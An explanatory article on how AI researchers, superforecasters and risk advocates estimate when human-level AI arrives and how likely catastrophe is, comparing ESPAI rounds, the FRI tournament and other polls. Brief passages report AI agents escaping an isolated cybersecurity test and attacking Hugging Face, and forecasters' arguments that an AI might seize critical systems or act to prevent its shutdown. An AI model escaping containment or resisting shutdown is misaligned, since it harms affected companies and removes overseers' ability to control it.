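# How likely experts think human-level AI and catastrophe are, and how individual risk advocates compare

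## What these probabilities measure

Forecasts about advanced AI usually concern when machines will match people at every kind of work, and how likely such machines are to cause a disaster from which humanity does not recover. Over the past decade, many people have estimated both. Some estimates come from surveys such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four times since 2016. It now draws its respondents from researchers who have recently published at six leading AI venues. Other estimates come from risk advocates, people who argue in public that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently strip it of power, and that this calls for action. People informally call the probability of such a disaster p(doom), often without defining it or giving a time limit.

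Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median researcher put the risk at 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The median was 25% in a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals well above that, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It puts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, below 0.01%.

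These probabilities aren't directly comparable as measures of who is more worried, because they concern different events over different periods. Two of them also summarise many people's opinions, while each of the others is one person's.

### Credence in something that can only happen once

A credence is the degree of belief a person has in a claim, stated as a probability. One way to pin it down is to offer someone a prize on either of two terms: she wins if it rains tomorrow, or she wins if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. If she does not mind which, her credence in rain is 30%. Nothing in this requires the event to repeat. (For human extinction the device creaks a little, since nobody could collect.)

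We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against what happens: it should rain on about three in ten of the days for which she says 30%. There is no such series for an AI catastrophe, because the first creation of machines more capable than humanity would happen only once. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks make sense together if the 10% is a credence, but would be hard to reconcile if he meant a measured rate.

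Logic and evidence still constrain these numbers. Nobody can coherently think extinction by 2036 more likely than extinction by 2100. A single outcome also provides some evidence. If 2100 passes without a catastrophe, someone who had put the chance of one by then at 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who had said 95% will have given it 5%, so the result favours the first over the second by 18 to 1. This comparison requires a deadline. AI Impacts sets none in its general question about catastrophe, so the sceptics can never be shown to have been right on that question.

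### Which machines

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI and gives the survey's two definitions of human-level AI. One of these, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judge what machines could feasibly do, whether or not they have been adopted for it. They also assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates for HLMI are conditional on no great war or collapse interrupting it.

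Full automation of labour (FAOL) is defined by occupations instead of tasks. It arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. The late-2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098, although one would expect nearly the same date for both, since occupations seem to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each earlier round, and write that they do not know why the dates differ so much.

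Even specialists sometimes get these definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question is explicitly about feasibility, "not adoption".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common term and has no fixed meaning. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The organisers of the February 2026 poll used it for a system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and they too asked about feasibility. The change from "every" to "more than 90%" can move a forecast by decades, because the date for HLMI or FAOL depends on the last task or occupation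 that machines become able to do. For example, two forecasters might both expect machines to be able to do 92% of today's jobs in 2035 and the last job in 2080. If one is asked about AGI in the poll's sense and the other about FAOL, their answers will be 45 years apart even though their expectations are the same. Including physical work can also make the date later. One respondent to the poll would have given a date one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only jobs done on a computer.

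### Which disaster

ESPAI respondents give a probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues 2024). Here, "extinction-level outcome" means either of these. Disempowerment is much vaguer than extinction. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future with billions of people still alive, and people disagree about how bad that would have to be to count. The February 2026 poll covered a similar pair of outcomes, but only up to 2100. One respondent put extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

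Some advocates mean literal extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. (The summary at the top of the article gives the period as "this decade", which would cut it from ten years to about four.) His figure covers a narrower event and a far shorter period than the median researcher's 10%. To be consistent, his answer to the ESPAI question would have to be at least as high as this figure, and it would be a good deal higher unless he thinks that disempowerment without extinction, and everything after 2036, add almost nothing to the risk.

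Other estimates cover catastrophes that humanity would survive. A panel of 272 experts convened by two MIT groups judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, has asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, according to Insider.gr, citing Bloomberg.

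### Splitting an overall risk

A total risk hides at least two judgements: whether the machines will exist by some date, and what happens if they do. If catastrophe can only come by way of HLMI, then

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(HLMI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given HLMI by 2100).

The last term is a conditional probability: how likely a person thinks catastrophe is if HLMI arrives by the date in question. Someone who thinks HLMI is 80% likely this century, and catastrophe 15% likely if it comes, has an overall risk of 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Someone who thinks HLMI is only 20% likely, but catastrophe 60% likely if it comes, also gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so a survey of overall risk would record the two as agreeing.

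The two agree about very little, even though both put the overall risk at 12%, and new evidence could make their estimates differ. If AI progressed so fast that both became sure HLMI would arrive by 2100, and nothing else changed, the first's estimate would rise to 15% and the second's to 60%. If researchers instead found a way to halve the danger from HLMI once built, both estimates would fall to 6%.

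The formula leaves out disasters that happen before HLMI arrives, such as an engineered virus made with the help of a weaker system. Including them means adding the probability that HLMI does not arrive times the probability of catastrophe in that case. With a 2% probability of catastrophe in that case, the first person's total rises by 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percentage points. The increase could be much larger for someone who mainly fears misuse of weaker systems.

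Public statements often give only one factor. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. It puts the probability of extinction close to 1 if superhuman AI is built with present methods, but leaves open whether anyone will build it. International Business Times Australia reports that Yudkowsky rejects a "polite percentage" altogether, which fits poorly with the figure of over 95% attributed to him. Someone could fully accept the book's thesis and still have a modest overall p(doom) if they expected governments to stop the work.

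AI Impacts collects both conditional and overall estimates. In one ESPAI question, respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Separate questions cover extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. On the formula above, the overall figure cannot exceed the conditional one. Yet Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the mean was 9% on the conditional question and 16.2% on the general overall question. Some respondents may have had dangers short of HLMI in mind, though it seems more likely that the different wording changed their answers. Either way, it would be a mistake to multiply one survey average by another to get a "true" total.

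### Median and mean

The median answer to both questions in those 2023 results was 5%. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 23.2%. If the most worried person then lowered their answer from 90 to 30%, the mean would drop to 11.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

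Estimates of AI risk nearly always include many small answers and a tail of large ones, so the mean is higher than the median. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the average answer you would get by picking respondents at random, so it gives full weight to the minority who gave high estimates. Either is a valid summary, but comparing one group's mean with another's median is misleading. Researchers in the late-2024 ESPAI round had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, and the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The two medians are 15 points apart. The gap shrinks to about 7 points if the researchers' mean is compared with the leaders' median, and grows to 24 if the researchers' median is compared with the leaders' mean.

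For dates, the choice between median and mean can shift the result by decades. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups for the year by which human-level AI, as the paper defined it, would be 50% likely. Across all groups, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so outlying answers could only pull the mean later. AI Impacts instead fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves into an aggregate forecast, and takes the year in which that forecast reaches 50%.

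### Two senses of "confident"

When people call a risk advocate confident, they may mean that she gives a high probability or a narrow range, and she can easily do one without the other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks humans would probably not control superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, if it were built, but he is very uncertain about when it will arrive. He believes it would have almost godlike power and that most likely nobody would control it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report. That is a high probability, but it is conditional on superintelligence arriving. In a January 2026 forecast, he put a 10% chance on its arrival by 2027 and reached 90% only in 2195, 168 years later.

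For a yes-or-no event like extinction, which has no spread of years, a narrow range means the person expects her estimate to change little as she learns more. Two people may both say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, one after tossing it a thousand times and the other after just picking it up. Ten heads in a row should change the second person's estimate much more than the first's. Hinton's 10% seems to be tentative, like the second person's estimate. Someone at 99.9% has little room to be so tentative, and neither does LeCun, whose figure of below 0.01% means he is nearly certain the event will not happen.

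Surveys also produce a narrow range around the average answer, which reflects sampling error rather than any respondent's uncertainty. The general extinction question in 2023 drew 1,321 answers, with a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. The sampling error on that mean is only about 1.2 points either way, while the middle half of the individual answers covered 19 points. Similarly, the band around the HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample; the respondents' predictions had not converged.

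## What surveys of AI researchers report

### An early poll of four groups

In 2012 and 2013, before AI Impacts began its series, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups with some claim to expertise in AI, and 170 replied (31%). They asked when respondents expected a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also called this high-level machine intelligence, but it is less demanding than ESPAI's HLMI, which has to beat people at every task and do so more cheaply.

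The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, and on average put 18% on the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
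| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The groups' dates for human-level AI were within ten years of each other, but the highest estimate of catastrophe was four times the lowest. The overall estimate of 18% depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. Two thirds of the replies came from the conference participants, many of whom had travelled to hear talks about general AI and its possible effects. The most-cited authors, who are closer to what most people mean by "AI researchers", gave 8%, but only 29 of them answered.

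### Four rounds of ESPAI

AI Impacts chose a population that is easier to define, everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They found email addresses for about 20,000 authors, offered each a $50 reward, and got answers from 15% of those they could reach.

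The fourth round, in December 2024, covered the same six venues. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. AI Impacts announces the report on its home page as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", which can't be right as worded because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The 2024 figures below are from Portfolio's press account of the report.

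| Round | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| Late 2024 | Same six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which first reported the results, gave that date, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

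The years in the table come from averaging curves fitted to respondents' answers, so they may be years that no respondent named. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half give its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then averages the curves. A gamma distribution starts at zero and can take a very long time to approach 100%. When someone answers "never", the analysts enter 100 million years, and Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of this number made no difference to the results.

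Averaging the curves mixes each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. Suppose half of the respondents were sure that HLMI would arrive in 2035 and the other half were sure that it would arrive in 2095. The aggregate forecast would jump to 50% in 2035 and stay there until 2095. The respondents would seem to have very little idea of the date, even though each of them was certain. So the 2023 aggregate, which gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, doesn't show how wide a typical researcher's own range was.

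There is some evidence that individual ranges are wide as well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, gives the median answers for FAOL before any curve-fitting: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Anyone who gave those three answers would be unsure of the date by a century and a half. (The aggregate forecast from the same round reached 50% after about 120 years, so the processing matters too.)

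AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single median year. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations to estimate a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These two points describe respondents' beliefs better than "2047" does. The middle of the combined forecast is also decades later than the HLMI date alone, because respondents expect all occupations to be automated much later than all tasks.

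### What moved the dates

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds, and another five years earlier in the fourth. Portfolio describes the whole change as a fall in the waiting time from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are time that passed, and the other 19 are a revision to the forecast.

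The 2023 date more likely moved because of events between the two rounds than because AI Impacts had started inviting authors from four more venues. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out, and two public letters about AI safety had drawn wide attention. To test whether the new venues mattered, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Where they checked, this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

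Researchers changed their minds surprisingly little about particular tasks, though. Both rounds included the same 32 narrower milestones. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average the expected date came forward by one year, compared with thirteen years for HLMI. This difference is partly to be expected, since respondents already thought most of the tasks were less than a decade away and had little room for a large shift. Even so, the wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. The events of 2023 seem to have changed researchers' sense of where the field was heading more than their estimates for particular steps. It is hard to see the new HLMI date as the sum of many small revisions, though it could still be right.

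In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents. When AI Impacts asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". Individual forecasts were so far apart that some of these people must have been wrong about what their colleagues thought.

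One question about what follows HLMI describes a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements speed up further improvements, and within five years technology is progressing more than ten times as fast. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument about as likely to be right as wrong. The median chance given to such explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20%. The median respondent in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. So the typical researcher takes a sudden jump to superintelligence seriously but doesn't expect one. This probably affects their estimates of catastrophe, since a slower transition would leave people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

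### Extinction-level outcomes

In 2022, only 149 people answered the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 15.7%. In 2023, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In late 2024, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points, probably because people answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone gives an answer between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more on the three questions about extinction, depending on the wording. In late 2024, 51% did, with the three wordings pooled. A shift of a few percentage points in that share could therefore account for the whole doubling.

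The rise in the mean could even be mostly due to chance. Portfolio reports 1,489 answers across the three wordings. If half of those were to the general question, as in 2023, and varied as much as before, the sampling error on the difference between the two rounds would be about two points either way, roughly the size of the rise. It is safer to say researchers were at least as worried in late 2024 as a year earlier than to say their worry had doubled.

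The pooled answers also show how much researchers differ. The mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. A quarter of the answers were at 1% or below, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so the lower and upper quartiles differ by a factor of 25. Hanania is right that the median doesn't show this spread. But the conclusion that a field so divided "can't agree on anything" goes too far, because near certainty of disaster and the belief that the risk is negligible are both minority views among the respondents.

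Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked respondents to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, the median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately. The median for "extremely bad" was still 5% in 2022 and 2023.

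Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to machine-learning researchers and, in results published in 2022, found a median of 2%. AI Impacts noted this result when it reported its own figure of 5%. Someone choosing a small round number might pick either 2% or 5%, so the two surveys may disagree less than the ratio suggests. Still, the lower result is a reason not to treat 5% as the profession's settled view.

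The mean on this question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean on the general question rose slightly. The first change suggests that researchers became calmer after ChatGPT and the second suggests the opposite, but the 149 answers to the general question in 2022 are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The 2023 mean of 9% is close to the mean of 8% that Müller and Bostrom found among the most-cited authors a decade earlier. Both questions assumed that the machines exist, but they defined the machines differently.

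AI Impacts put each extinction question to only some of its respondents, a possible objection to the results. It explains in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, drawn from four versions. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. This is a fair reply about the typical answer, but it doesn't address whether the many researchers who never opened the survey differ from those who did. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a difference in 2023 and found none big enough to change the results much.

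### Optimists who give disaster a real chance

In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This group made up about a third of all respondents.

A respondent can consistently be optimistic about AI and still see some chance of catastrophe. For example, someone who gives 35% to an extremely good outcome, 30% to good, 17% to neutral, 10% to bad and 8% to extremely bad is an optimist, but she also thinks the technology she works on has an 8% chance of ending in catastrophe. A journalist could truthfully describe her as hopeful about AI or as seeing a risk of catastrophe.

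Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good, 59% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Nearly two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts sums up the 2023 results as showing "few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI". Only one respondent in ten put 25% or more on an extremely bad outcome. In late 2024, 26% gave a probability that high, but they were answering the extinction questions, which had drawn higher answers in 2023 as well. The difference between the two shares therefore doesn't show that the most worried group more than doubled.

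A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other risks. When AI Impacts asked in late 2024 which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents chose the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% chose the large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% chose each of three others: dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. Only 46% chose a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

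These results are compatible with a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction. Respondents already see deepfakes every day, and a person can reasonably rate a near-certain harm as more pressing than an unlikely catastrophe. Still, a 10% chance of extinction would outweigh most certain harms on almost any way of counting. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents who call a scenario "concerning" may mean that it is likely or that it would be terrible.

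Respondents also have mixed views about the danger that risk advocates stress most, AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In 2023 AI Impacts summarized for them the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. They also judged how likely at least some leading systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. The median respondent thought only one of these, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not.

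Although the extinction median rose, respondents' views on policy moved only slightly towards caution. AI Impacts asks what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. In late 2024, 34% chose each and 29% chose the current speed, while support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more on safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more than it did.

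### After the 2024 answers

Respondents to the fourth round answered before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 came out, and before the events of summer 2026. SMARTmania recounts that in July agents built by OpenAI escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development. The HLMI date in the 2023 round was thirteen years earlier than in the round only fourteen months before, so 2042 and 10% may not be what researchers think now.

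In a small, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible.

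That would put the median respondent's date for AGI no later than 2031, more than a decade before the ESPAI date for HLMI. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since a system can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks without being able to rewire a house, and Cybernews didn't require AGI to be cheaper than a human worker. Opinion may also have moved since 2024, but the two effects can't be separated because Cybernews didn't repeat the ESPAI question.

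Of the 103 respondents, 66% thought that AGI existed or would exist within five years, and 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have compared their answers while filling in a short online form.

In the Cybernews poll, 30% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major danger to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not plausible at all. Yet 49% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very good or fairly good, while 19% expected it to be somewhat negative and 10% extremely negative. The 10% figure looks like the ESPAI median, but it is the share of people who expect an extremely negative effect, whereas the ESPAI median is the probability that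 a typical respondent gives to one. A researcher who thinks disaster is 20% likely and a good outcome 80% likely would count among the optimists in the Cybernews poll.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that almost 40% of respondents to a Cybernews survey wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems, and that more than half wanted them to either slow or stop it. In the ESPAI round of late 2024, only 34% preferred a slower pace. The comparison is weak, although the events of 2026 may well have changed minds. With 103 respondents, the sampling error on a share near one half would be about ten percentage points either way, even if they were a random sample. Cybernews also defined researchers more loosely, accepting people who had contributed to preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed, whereas AI Impacts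 draws only on authors at six selective venues for ESPAI.

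## Forecasters and sceptics with later dates or lower risk

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them and a group of specialists how likely an AI catastrophe was, and the superforecasters gave the lower estimate both times. Some well-known computer scientists are more sceptical still. A few think the danger is negligible, while others think nobody has good grounds for putting a number on it, which has different consequences for policy.

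### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She probably swapped the numbers, since 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.

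Only about 30 AI experts answered those questions, and they were not representative of the field. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

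Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts. The institute paid prizes for persuasive written reasons as well as accuracy, because it hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce a shared estimate.

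For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, because participants couldn't wait until 2100 for a prize and couldn't collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and she was scored on how close her predictions of their answers came. Someone who thought the risk was 10% but expected the superforecasters to say 0.5% could honestly report both. The method rewards people for understanding how others reason, and the institute hopes that people who do this well also forecast accurately.

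These were the median answers:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Neither figure can be compared directly with the ESPAI median of 5% from the same year, because the ESPAI question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, which the tournament left out.

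The tournament's median forecasts for extinction from any cause were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. These figures are higher than those for AI but are sometimes given as the AI results. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, presented them that way in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

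The participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. Nobody knows whether reciprocal scores track accuracy over decades, so the lower numbers may not be more accurate. Superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

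### Why the superforecasters gave low numbers

Many of the sceptical superforecasters thought that AI in 2022 was going through another round of hype. According to McCluskey, they knew that human-level AI had seemed about thirty years away for 75 years, and they remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. They inferred that the people who predict the largest effects from a new technology are usually wrong. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but forecasters can't use it to identify an exception, if there is one. McCluskey couldn't get many of them to look closely enough at recent progress to see why he disagreed.

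Doubt about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the superforecasters' low estimate, however. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. This assumption raised the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, still well below the AI experts' estimate, which rose from 2% to 6%. (The 0.225% figure differs from the earlier 0.38% because not everyone answered the follow-up.) The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, so those scenarios contributed roughly 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, to their total estimate.

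The remaining difference comes from what people expected to happen once such machines exist. In their written summaries, the sceptical forecasters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would defend themselves. They also expected governments to regulate AI, and thought people would refuse to put it in charge of critical systems because the risk would be obvious. The more worried forecasters replied that AI would get control of those systems because it would be so much more efficient, and that an AI might act first to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

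The argument about remote populations is strong against extinction but much weaker against lesser catastrophes, since an AI could take control of the world's industry without reaching every island. This may be why superforecasters give catastrophe a probability several times higher than extinction. The arguments about regulation and human caution matter more, because regulation and caution would lower every kind of AI risk. But these arguments depend on how institutions behave under competitive pressure, and a record of accurate short-range forecasts about other subjects doesn't settle that.

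The superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely, but they still made AI a priority for extra resources. They thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

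Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before they could be proved wrong. People who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that paired sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% with concerned participants who put it at 20%, and the two groups still disagreed afterwards.

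The individual estimates behind the medians vary widely. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the answer format. A separate survey of the public got far lower answers when it asked for odds instead of percentages. It would therefore be unwise to read much into a difference such as that between 0.38% and 0.2%.

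### Later dates in the 2026 expert panel

The tournament is now four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

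The demanding definition of AGI required a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

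The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees on AGI this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions, but the difference is large enough to matter when comparing the panel with other surveys.

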